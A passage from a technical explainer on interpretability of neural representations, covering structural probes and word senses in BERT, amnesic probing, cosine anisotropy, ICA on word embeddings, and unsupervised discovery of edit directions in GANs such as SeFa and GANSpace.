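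| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Input vectors averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Input vectors after a network with random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

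The fairest comparison is with the random network, which mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector but hasn't learned how to do this. BERT scores 20 to 23 percentage points higher. The random network still finds 60% of the links without any learned grammar, because many words depend on a neighbour. The best-scoring layers are a little past the middle of BERT.

The matrix *B* can also be small. Results stopped improving once it produced 64 or 128 numbers per word, although the larger BERT's vectors have 1,024. Trees therefore take up a small part of the space, which leaves room for the other information BERT encodes about a word.

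The probe is a mediocre parser. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares it with a simple parser that has the same parameters but a different training objective. In English, the parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in the tree, but the probe's distances correlated better with tree distances. Hewitt and Manning had expected more powerful probes to parse better. They chose theirs to test the strict hypothesis that one fixed linear map turns distances between all pairs of words into tree distances.

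### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) gives a reason. Plain distances cannot reproduce even the parse tree for "Hungry young chefs cook". "Hungry" and "young" would each have to be at distance 1 from "chefs" and 2 from each other, which puts "chefs" halfway between them. By the same argument, "chefs" is halfway between "hungry" and "cook". "Young" and "cook" would then be at the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

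Squared distances avoid the problem if every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other links. By Pythagoras' theorem, two words *m* links apart are then separated by a squared distance of *m*. The first three numbers in the example work this way. A tree of *n* words has *n* − 1 links, so it needs *n* − 1 perpendicular directions.

A network could get approximately the right distances without coordinating these directions across the whole sentence. It could place each word at a random step from the word it depends on, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. In 64 dimensions, with normally distributed steps, the squared distance would typically be off by 0.18 for one link and by 0.7 for a path of four links.

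In an ideal tree embedding, every link would have a squared length of 1 after the probe's transformation, but Coenen and colleagues found that BERT's averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link. A verb is close to its particle (as in "give up") and far from a passive auxiliary (as in "was eaten"). The researchers suggest that BERT encodes more about grammatical links than the tree does.

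*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) examines the transformed vectors as well as the distances between them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the resulting hypothesis that the offset between two linked words encodes the type of link, much as the offset from "man" to "woman" encodes gender. A network that gives each relation a consistent direction must place words with the same role closer together than the ideal tree allows. If "hungry" and "young" had exactly the same offset from "chefs", they would coincide instead of being two steps apart. If their offsets had a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance between them would be 1 instead of 2.

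Grammar can also be read from BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token in a layer. For each pair of tokens, Coenen and colleagues collected all the weights across the network and trained linear classifiers on them. One classifier detected whether the two words were grammatically linked with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Another identified which of 30 types of link they had, with 71.9% accuracy.

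### Structural probes on newer models

Researchers have since applied the probe to other languages and to much larger models. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews work on multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages. The same matrix recovered tree distances in all the languages tested, so these languages share at least part of a subspace for grammar.

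*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) apply the method to large language models. Both train a separate matrix at each layer and keep the 64-dimension limit from the work on BERT, so their use of that limit isn't independent evidence that 64 dimensions are enough for newer models.

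*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* uses the probe's distances to test a more detailed theory of grammar, by comparing corresponding pairs of words in different sentence constructions. The average squared distance was between 2 and 3, and the constructions changed it by about 0.1 to 0.5, a modest effect of about 5% to 20%. Distances in BERT already differed by more than that between types of grammatical link.

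*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the structural probe alongside a later extension, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link between words. The original distance probe predicts neither, so it would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same tree.

### Word senses

To see whether BERT's vectors separate the senses of a word, Coenen and colleagues collected the vectors for a given word from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. The vectors for "die" formed three clearly separate clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, a sentence's position was related to how many people died.

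Such plots are only suggestive, because the program that draws them (UMAP) preserves which points are neighbours better than it does distances between groups. Coenen and colleagues therefore tested the clusters with a simple classifier. They averaged the vectors for each of 33,362 senses in SemCor, then assigned each new occurrence of a word to whichever of the word's senses had the nearest average. For words missing from the training data, they used the most common sense. The classifier scored 71.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, which was higher than any earlier published result. ELMo scored 70.1 with the same method, and always choosing the most frequent sense scored 64.8. The classifier's score rose steadily from layer to layer.

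The margin over the simplest baseline is 6.3 points, so BERT's vectors clearly contain information about word senses. But other words probably don't all form clusters as neat as those for "die".

They next trained a matrix to bring occurrences with the same sense closer together and push different senses apart. It raised the score only slightly, to 71.5. To find out how many dimensions word senses need, they compared trained matrices of different sizes with random ones:

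| Dimensions kept | Accuracy, trained matrix | Accuracy, random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| 128 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 61.0% |

The trained matrix loses almost nothing at 128 dimensions, but a random matrix of that size also loses little, because random projections roughly preserve distances. The trained matrix has a clearer advantage at 16 dimensions, where it scores 4.3 points higher, but at that size it barely beats choosing the most frequent sense.

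### Separate subspaces for sense and grammar

Coenen and colleagues propose that a word's position in BERT's space can reflect both its grammar and its sense because the two occupy separate subspaces. Their evidence is a short comparison of the sense matrix *A* with the structural probe's matrix *B*. If the subspaces are perpendicular, the product $AB^\top$ is zero. They found that the singular values of this product, which measure how strongly the subspaces overlap, fall towards zero faster than those of *A* or *B* alone.

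This would happen even if the subspaces were the same. If *A* and *B* were identical, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25, their product would have singular values 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, which fall faster. To show that the subspaces are perpendicular, even the largest singular value of the product would have to be small. Some separation is also expected by chance. For random 64-dimensional and 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, a direction in the first has on average only a sixth of its squared length in the second. The hypothesis is plausible, but this test provides little evidence for or against it.

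Changing BERT's input gives better evidence of how its sense vectors behave. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the combined sentences, the vectors for the shared word moved towards the average vector for the wrong sense. In the last layer, the share of vectors closer to the wrong average rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. Applying the trained sense matrix reduced the share in the combined sentences only to 7.31%. BERT evidently mixes meaning from nearby words into a word's vector, even where a reader would keep the two halves of the sentence apart.

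### Probes that learn the task

With enough labelled examples, a probe could learn to tag parts of speech by memorising, for instance, that "the" is always a determiner. It would only need to identify the word, which it can do from nearly any vector.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Since these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only get them right by memorising words. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word a rule that linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

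They ran the tests on ELMo's first layer, not on BERT:

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

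For parts of speech, the large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but can memorise far more. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Even a linear probe learned random labels for 71% of the words, so using one doesn't rule out memorisation.

Selectivity can also reverse the comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from word identity, which the probe can read more easily from that layer.

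Their control is limited because accuracy on random labels shows how much a probe can memorise, but not how much it memorised on the real task. For the structural probe, the comparison with other vectors addresses this concern more directly. If the probe could build trees from word identities alone, it would have done well on ELMo's input vectors, but it recovered only 26.8% of the links from them.

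### Removing grammar from BERT

Even a perfectly selective probe can find information that BERT never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removed grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and checked whether its word predictions got worse. It used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict a property and deletes the directions the classifier relies on. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions.

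They applied this to the last layer of the smaller BERT, replacing each word with a mask marker, as in BERT's training. Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 57% of the masked words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words predicted after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 71.2% | 11.4% | all 768 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
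| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3% | 13.2% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Information can be easy to read out of BERT but matter little to its predictions. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, but deleting this information lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. For named entities, such as people and places, the probe beats guessing by less than five points, yet deletion lowered accuracy by more than nine. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible, deleting phrase boundaries slightly improved accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% for starts and 94.3% for ends.

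The layer where a property is easiest to read is a poor guide to where BERT uses it. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues deleted them from earlier layers, the effect was largest in the middle, around layers 5 to 7. For hidden words, probes read coarse part-of-speech tags accurately only towards the last layers, but deleting the tags did great damage at layer 3 as well as at layer 12.

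The drop in accuracy also depends on the kind of word. Without coarse part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final".

The experiment is inconclusive for dependency links. The procedure and its random control both deleted every direction in the vectors, leaving BERT with no information about the sentence, so it could only make the same guess every time. With visible words, deletion removed 738 of the 768 directions and reduced accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% for random deletion. Elazar and colleagues then gave the correct link types back to the network and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 73.8%, below the original 94.1%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

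This check is weaker evidence for the properties that did recover, because the coarse tags also provide a useful hint. For hidden words, supplying the tags raised accuracy to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. Some of that recovery comes from knowing, for example, that a hidden word is a noun, and not from repairing the damage.

Reading a property takes far fewer directions than this procedure deletes. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo tagged parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy even when limited to ten dimensions. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry* (2021) finds that grammatical features of BERT and ELMo lie in small subspaces, which mostly don't line up with single neurons. Relations between words take more dimensions than categories such as parts of speech. As with gender in word2vec, a few directions can be enough to read a property even though weaker traces of it remain in many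 others.

But the large numbers of deleted directions also come from the method. LEACE, which makes the groups' average vectors equal, needs to change at most one direction fewer than there are labels, so at most 11 for the 12 coarse tags. Iterative nullspace projection deleted 240. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments on BERT with LEACE and with mean projection, a similar method based on group averages. All three methods reduced the probes' accuracy to roughly that of guessing the most common label, but iterative nullspace projection had a much larger effect on BERT, so much of the damage in the original experiments was probably collateral. This criticism applies less to the finding about phrase boundaries, because a method that deletes too much should exaggerate BERT's use of a property rather than hide it.

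### Why cosine similarity misleads

Many studies of BERT compare vectors by their cosine, as people do with word2vec, instead of training a probe. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) showed that this measure needs a correction for BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), because their vectors crowd into a narrow cone. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average cosine between two random words would be 0. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors are more crowded in the upper layers, although the last layer is less extreme than the one before. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) likewise found BERT's vectors more spread out than GPT-2's.

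A shared component is enough to produce such a cone. Suppose each vector is the sum of a vector *m*, the same for all words, and an individual part that is unrelated from word to word. If the two parts are equally long, any two unrelated words have a cosine of about 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 between "bank" in two sentences would then be no higher than the cosine between unrelated words.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine of random words in the same layer. After the correction, a word's vectors in different sentences were still more alike than those of different words, but they became less alike in higher layers. The vectors of words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most, although these words have few senses. BERT therefore adjusts a word's vector to the sentence instead of using one fixed vector for each dictionary sense. A classifier can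 still use the sense clusters, but the vectors vary within each cluster.

Ethayarajh also reports that, on average, a static vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. This figure is the percentage of variance that one direction explains for a single word, minus the percentage that one direction explains for a random mixture of words. If these were 40% and 36%, the reported figure would be 4%. It therefore measures the little that a word's own static vector adds to what all words share, and the percentage before subtraction could be well above 5%.

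The crowding can come from very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that often just one to three coordinates dominate cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these are not the coordinates that matter most to the model's behaviour. To see how one coordinate can do this, suppose two unrelated words have 768 numbers each. In 767 of them the values vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and in the last both words have the value 30. The cosine is then about

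$$\frac{30^2}{30^2+767}=0.54$$

If the last value is 10 for one of the words instead, the cosine drops to 0.25, although nothing else has changed.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The coordinate in the example that is always near 30 then no longer adds to the similarity of unrelated words. Standardising also stops a coordinate from dominating just because its values vary more than the others'.

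The structural probe avoids most of this problem. It uses the difference $h_i-h_j$, which cancels any component the two vectors share, and training can give a dominant coordinate a small weight in *B*. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* also standardises the vectors before training the probe.

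## Finding axes without labels

A probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled. To find others, researchers choose axes by a statistical property of the vectors, such as how widely they spread along an axis. They then look at the words or pictures at the ends of each axis to see whether the axis has a meaning. This works fairly well for word vectors. But PG-GAN's latent codes are random numbers with no structure of their own, so for image generators the search has to use the network that turns the codes into pictures.

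### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between ten pairs of words to find a gender direction. PCA can also be applied to a whole vocabulary, which requires no pairs and gives a full set of axes on which the words' values are uncorrelated.

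But variance is a poor guide to meaning, as the stretched four-word example shows:

| Word | Principal components | Whitened | Rotated by ICA (gender, age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| girl | (2.83, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |
| man | (−2.83, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| boy | (0, −1.41) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, −1) |

The first principal component runs from "man" to "girl" because the vectors vary most in that direction. In real word vectors, the leading components tend to reflect very broad properties. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira note in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* that the top few encode word frequency. Musil and Mareček, in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, give verbs versus nouns as a typical first component.

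Dividing the values on each component by their standard deviation whitens the vectors, as in the third column. The whitened vectors vary equally in every direction, and still do after any rotation, so choosing a rotation requires some feature of the data other than variance.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) was developed to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a Gaussian distribution than the quantities themselves. An axis that mixes several concepts should therefore look more Gaussian than an axis for one concept. ICA whitens the vectors, then rotates them to make the values on each axis as non-Gaussian as possible.

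One measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the whitened values minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose two independent concepts both have kurtosis $\kappa$. An axis at an angle $\theta$ to one of them, turned towards the other, has kurtosis

$$\kappa(\theta) = \kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

which at 45 degrees is half of $\kappa$. In the four-word example, gender is +1 for two words and −1 for the other two, so its kurtosis is −2, while that of the whitened axes is −1. Rotating until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible gives the last column of the table, where gender and age have an axis each. Concepts that apply to few words stand out even more. If one word in a hundred has to do with cars, that concept has a kurtosis of about 95, compared with 48 for an equal mixture with another concept just as rare.

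ICA also removes most of the arbitrariness of word2vec's coordinates. Whitening undoes any stretching and the final rotation undoes any turning, so in principle ICA finds the same axes whichever version of the vectors training produced. Only the order and signs of the axes remain arbitrary.

Varimax is an older rotation method from factor analysis. It maximises the variance of the squared values on each axis, which favours axes with a few large values and many small ones. Park, Bak and Oh rotated word vectors in 2017 to make their axes easier to interpret. On whitened vectors, varimax amounts to maximising the average fourth power, so it can find a rare concept such as cars much as ICA does. But it would choose the wrong axes for the four words, because the average fourth power is 2 on the mixed axes and only 1 on the gender axis. FastICA, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used, favours axes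 whose values depart from a Gaussian in either direction. It measures the departure with log cosh *x*, which gives extreme values less weight than a fourth power does.

### Themes in word vectors

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained word2vec's skip-gram model on 17 million words of text, with 300 numbers per word, and ran ICA on the vectors. They name each axis after its top word. The axis [cars] has "cars", "car" and "ferrari" among its highest words, and [dishes] has "dishes", "meat" and "noodles". "Ferrari" also has a high value on [italian], so its meaning is roughly

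$$\text{ferrari} = [\text{cars}] + [\text{italian}]$$

In the same way, "kurosawa" is [film] plus [japanese], and "sushi" is [japanese] plus [dishes]. Some combinations don't occur. For example, no word had high values on both [dishes] and [cars]. Korchinski and colleagues' model of text would predict sums like these, because in that model a word's vector is a sum of contributions from independent attributes.

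Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA with other methods using their automatic word intrusion test. The score is the intruder's distance from the top words divided by the top words' distance from one another, so a score near 1 means the top words are about as far from one another as from the intruder. ZCA whitening, which keeps the axes as close as possible to the original coordinates, scored 1.04. Principal components scored 1.13, varimax 1.26 and ICA 1.57. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the distances between words, so the scores differ only because each method puts different words at the top of its axes.

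This test may favour ICA, because ICA looks for axes on which a small group of words stands far out from the rest, and such words tend to be close together in the embedding. Musil and Mareček tested separately whether people recognise a theme in these words, using three human judges. They trained word2vec on news and parliamentary text with 512 numbers per word, extracted 512 components, and tested both ends of each one, for a total of 1,024 questions. The judges found the intruder in 42% of the questions for ICA and 31% for the original coordinates, where guessing would give 20%. All three agreed on the right word in 190 questions for ICA and 90 for the original coordinates.

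If judges either recognise a theme or guess, these scores mean that about 27% of the ends had a recognisable theme with ICA and 14% without it. Most ICA components have a meaning at one end only. On the [cars] axis, for example, the car words are at one end and nearly all other words are close to zero. In the embeddings that Musil and Mareček examined, about 360 of the 512 components had this one-sided shape. If each component has at most one meaningful end, the 27% figure means that a little over half of the ICA components had a recognisable theme. Musil and Mareček think that the components without a clear side mostly contain noise.

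They repeated the test with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, in place of the judges. It tended to pick words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times with the intruder in a different place and required three correct answers. GPT-3.5 found the intruder in 46% of the questions for ICA, 28% for the original coordinates and 27% for principal components. Principal components may do badly because PCA puts as much information as possible into the first few components, leaving mostly noise in the hundreds that follow.

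To find words that combine two components, Musil and Mareček also multiplied each word's values on them. A product is high only if both values are high, whereas a sum can be high because of one of them. In an embedding trained on fiction, multiplying the components for sounds and animals gave "growl", "barking" and "purr". Sounds and doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak", and units and money gave "dollars" and "cents".

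Most of these components are narrower than the concepts people usually ask about. One component from the news text groups the surnames of famous people whose first name is David, and others group basketball scores or percentages. ICA can show what a corpus is about, but users can't direct it to find a particular concept, such as gender. Repeated runs also differ slightly because the algorithm starts from a random point, although many components from one run each match only one component from another.

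ICA has trouble with correlated concepts too, because whitening forces its axes to be uncorrelated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.42, as age and gender do in PG-GAN's faces, no pair of uncorrelated axes can match both exactly. The best compromise would put each axis about 12 degrees from its concept, which is close enough to read the concept, but changing the concept along that axis would have a small side effect. ICA also finds at most as many axes as there are dimensions, while sparse dictionaries can have more elements than dimensions.

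### Matching axes across languages and models

Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the structure that ICA finds as universal. They took 300-dimensional embeddings that others had trained separately on English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese text, and ran ICA on 50,000 words of each language. They then used bilingual dictionaries to pair each English axis with the most correlated axis in each other language. The best-matched axes correspond to first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Principal components matched much less well.

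Choosing the best of 90,000 possible pairs would produce some matches by chance, but only weak ones. Across the roughly 5,000 English words in the dictionaries, two unrelated axes would typically have a correlation of about 0.01. The published heatmaps are more selective, since they show only the 100 axes out of 300 that agree best, with five words for each.

Translating single words is a stricter test, because the nearest vector in the other language must belong to the right word out of 50,000. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran this test from English to Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian with two collections of embeddings. They compared ICA with two methods that use a dictionary to fit a map from one language to the other, one by least squares and one restricted to rotations and reflections. They also repeated the test after randomly rotating and stretching each language's vectors.

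| Words translated correctly | 157 languages | MUSE | 157 languages, distorted | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, with dictionary | 84.7% | 78.9% | 55.3% | 51.4% |
| Rotation, with dictionary | 85.0% | 78.4% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 43.3% |
| Principal components | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A score of 19.5% is thousands of times better than chance, so the languages clearly share many axes. But a linear map fitted with a dictionary translates about four times as many words correctly in the first collection and nearly twice as many in the second, so the languages have much more in common than ICA's axes capture. "Universal" fairly describes the broad themes, but not all 300 coordinates.

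Differences in how the two collections were trained seem a likelier reason for ICA's better results on MUSE than the one Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest, which is that MUSE's embeddings were already aligned across languages. ICA's score on MUSE was the same after the random distortion, which destroys any such alignment, so a linear alignment should make no difference to ICA.

The same study also compared word vectors with BERT's vectors for 100,000 tokens in context. The best-matched axes included ones for first names, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. For images, the study took the embeddings of 100,000 photographs from five recognition networks and linked them to word vectors through the names of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One network had learned to match pictures with text, so its agreement with word vectors is unsurprising. Two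 others, ResMLP and Swin Transformer, also matched well, but networks of this kind usually learn to recognise ImageNet's own categories, so some of the agreement may come from shared labels. All five networks recognise images, and the result doesn't apply to the input of a network that generates them.

### Why PG-GAN needs a different method

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of zero, and the formula for a rotated axis then gives zero at every angle. All other measures of non-Gaussianity are also the same at every angle. ICA therefore has nothing to find in latent codes drawn from a Gaussian, however many codes one collects. Rescaling them to lie on a sphere, as PG-GAN does, doesn't help. (This rotational symmetry is also behind a theorem that networks cannot be relied on to learn separate concepts from unlabelled data without further assumptions.)

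The generator breaks the symmetry because it responds strongly to some changes in the code and weakly to others. Three methods from 2020 use this in different ways.

GANSpace, by Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), applies PCA inside the generator. For StyleGAN, they drew a million random codes *z*, computed the second code *w* for each and found the principal components of *w*. This took two minutes. BigGAN, a generator that makes pictures of a chosen category, has no *w*, so they found the principal components of the first layer's output and then used regression to find the direction in *z* that goes with each component.

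The early components mostly controlled large changes in shape and viewpoint. In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and its background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead kept almost nothing constant. In BigGAN, one component zoomed in or out in every category that Härkönen and colleagues tried. The first 100 components of the face model accounted for 85% of the variance, and the rest made only small adjustments.

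Many components mixed concepts. In the face model, one component both turned the head and changed gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduced this mixing by changing *w* for only some of the generator's layers. Applying that component to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation of the head, and changing later layers gave controls for hair colour and lighting. Other mixtures persisted. Making a car sportier also put more open road behind it, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. The lipstick edit had little effect on men's faces, and the wrinkle edit had no significant effect on children's. The model also could not make a child look masculine. Karras and colleagues described this kind of gap, which occurs when the training photographs lack a combination of attributes.

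ICA would probably do little better on StyleGAN2's *w* than on *z*. Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal components of *w* were already almost independent and that their distributions looked nearly Gaussian, with some asymmetry. ICA relies on non-Gaussian structure to find axes, and *w* has little of it. Word vectors have more, in the form of long tails of words about topics such as cars or dishes.

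### Reading directions from the weights

Härkönen and colleagues tested GANSpace on BigGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, but not on PG-GAN. SeFa (semantic factorization), by Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, does cover PG-GAN, and it needs no sample of codes at all. The generator's first step multiplies the code by a matrix *A* of trained weights and adds a constant *b*. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ therefore changes the output of this step by the same amount for every image:

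$$A(z+\alpha n)+b = (Az+b)+\alpha A n$$

If *An* is zero, moving along *n* does not change the picture. Shen and Zhou look for the unit vector *n* that makes *An* as long as possible, which means maximising $n^\top A^\top A\,n$. The solution is the eigenvector of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the next-best perpendicular directions are the eigenvectors with the next-largest eigenvalues. In PG-GAN, *A* maps 512 numbers to 8,192, and the calculation takes less than a second.

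Suppose that a generator had only two numbers in its code and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 16 and 4. A step of length 1 along (1, 1) changes the first layer's output by 4, and a step of the same length along (1, −1) changes it by 2. Raising either coordinate alone would combine the two changes. The code's rotation is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the result, because if training had produced the same generator with its codes rotated, SeFa's directions would rotate with them and change the pictures in the same way.

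GANSpace's method for BigGAN gives the same directions as SeFa when applied to a first layer of this linear form, although *OptGAN* (2022) contrasts SeFa, as approximately PCA on the weights, with GANSpace's PCA on latent vectors. When the coordinates of *z* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the layer's output has the covariance matrix $AA^\top$, and the regression back to *z* turns its eigenvectors into those of $A^\top A$, which are SeFa's directions. In practice, the results differ slightly because SeFa normally rescales the weights first. SeFa's results on PG-GAN are therefore a good indication of what GANSpace would find in PG-GAN's first layer.

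Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 of PG-GAN's faces along the directions that best matched familiar attributes, and scored the results with a classifier trained on CelebA, as for InterFaceGAN:

| SeFa direction | Change in pose score | Change in gender score | Change in age score | Change in eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
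| Age | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Smile | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.16 |

For pose, SeFa does about as well as InterFaceGAN, whose labelled direction raised the pose score by 0.53. SeFa's gender direction is nearly as strong as InterFaceGAN's, but it changed the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN. SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. Shen and Zhou list the same results for eyeglasses as for gender, and the eyeglasses score rose by only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for InterFaceGAN. They explain that SeFa searches for large changes, so it misses eyeglasses, which are not a large variation.

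SeFa also measures a change by its size after the first layer, but later layers can enlarge or shrink its effect on the picture, so a concept that people notice at once may depend on a small change in the first layer.

However, SeFa found directions in PG-GAN for brightness, hair colour and several hairstyles, for which Shen and Zhou had no ready-made classifiers. They also tested it on StyleGAN models of five subjects, including anime faces and street scenes, and had ten people judge the results. Only 9 to 15 of the top 50 directions for the first two layers made an obvious or meaningful change, depending on the subject, so a direction with a large eigenvalue does not necessarily match a visible concept.

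In the SeFa paper's own comparison with GANSpace on StyleGAN's faces, judges preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time, a modest lead.

### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, use the finished pictures instead of the first layer. They leave the generator unchanged and train a set of *K* directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. At each step, a program draws a random code *z*, picks direction *k* and a step size $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, and generates one picture from *z* and one from the shifted code. The reconstructor receives both pictures and has to predict which direction produced the change and how large the step was. Training minimises

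$$L_{\text{direction}}(k,\hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|$$

where $\hat k$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ are the predictions and the first term is the usual loss for classification. The directions and the reconstructor improve together, so the directions move towards changes that are easy to distinguish from one another.

Two precautions stop the training from finding trivial solutions. Directions with no limit on their length grew so long that each one turned nearly every code into the same picture, which made that direction very easy to identify. Voynov and Babenko therefore fixed the length at 1. Predicting the step size also helps, because it forces each direction to have a gradual effect.

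Voynov and Babenko tried their method on four generators. For PG-GAN's faces, they trained 200 directions in the 512-dimensional latent space over 200,000 steps. Across the generators, they found directions for familiar changes and also one that removes the background from a picture, which they used to make training data for a program that locates the main object in a photograph. Shen and colleagues had suggested using a classifier to find a background direction, but this method found one without labels.

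But a change that is easy to recognise may still involve several concepts. In the four-word example, one direction could make faces more feminine and older, and another more feminine and younger. A reconstructor could tell them apart as easily as it could tell gender from age. Voynov and Babenko acknowledge that a high score for the reconstructor doesn't directly show that the directions are interpretable, so they also asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed only one thing.

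### A vocabulary for a generator

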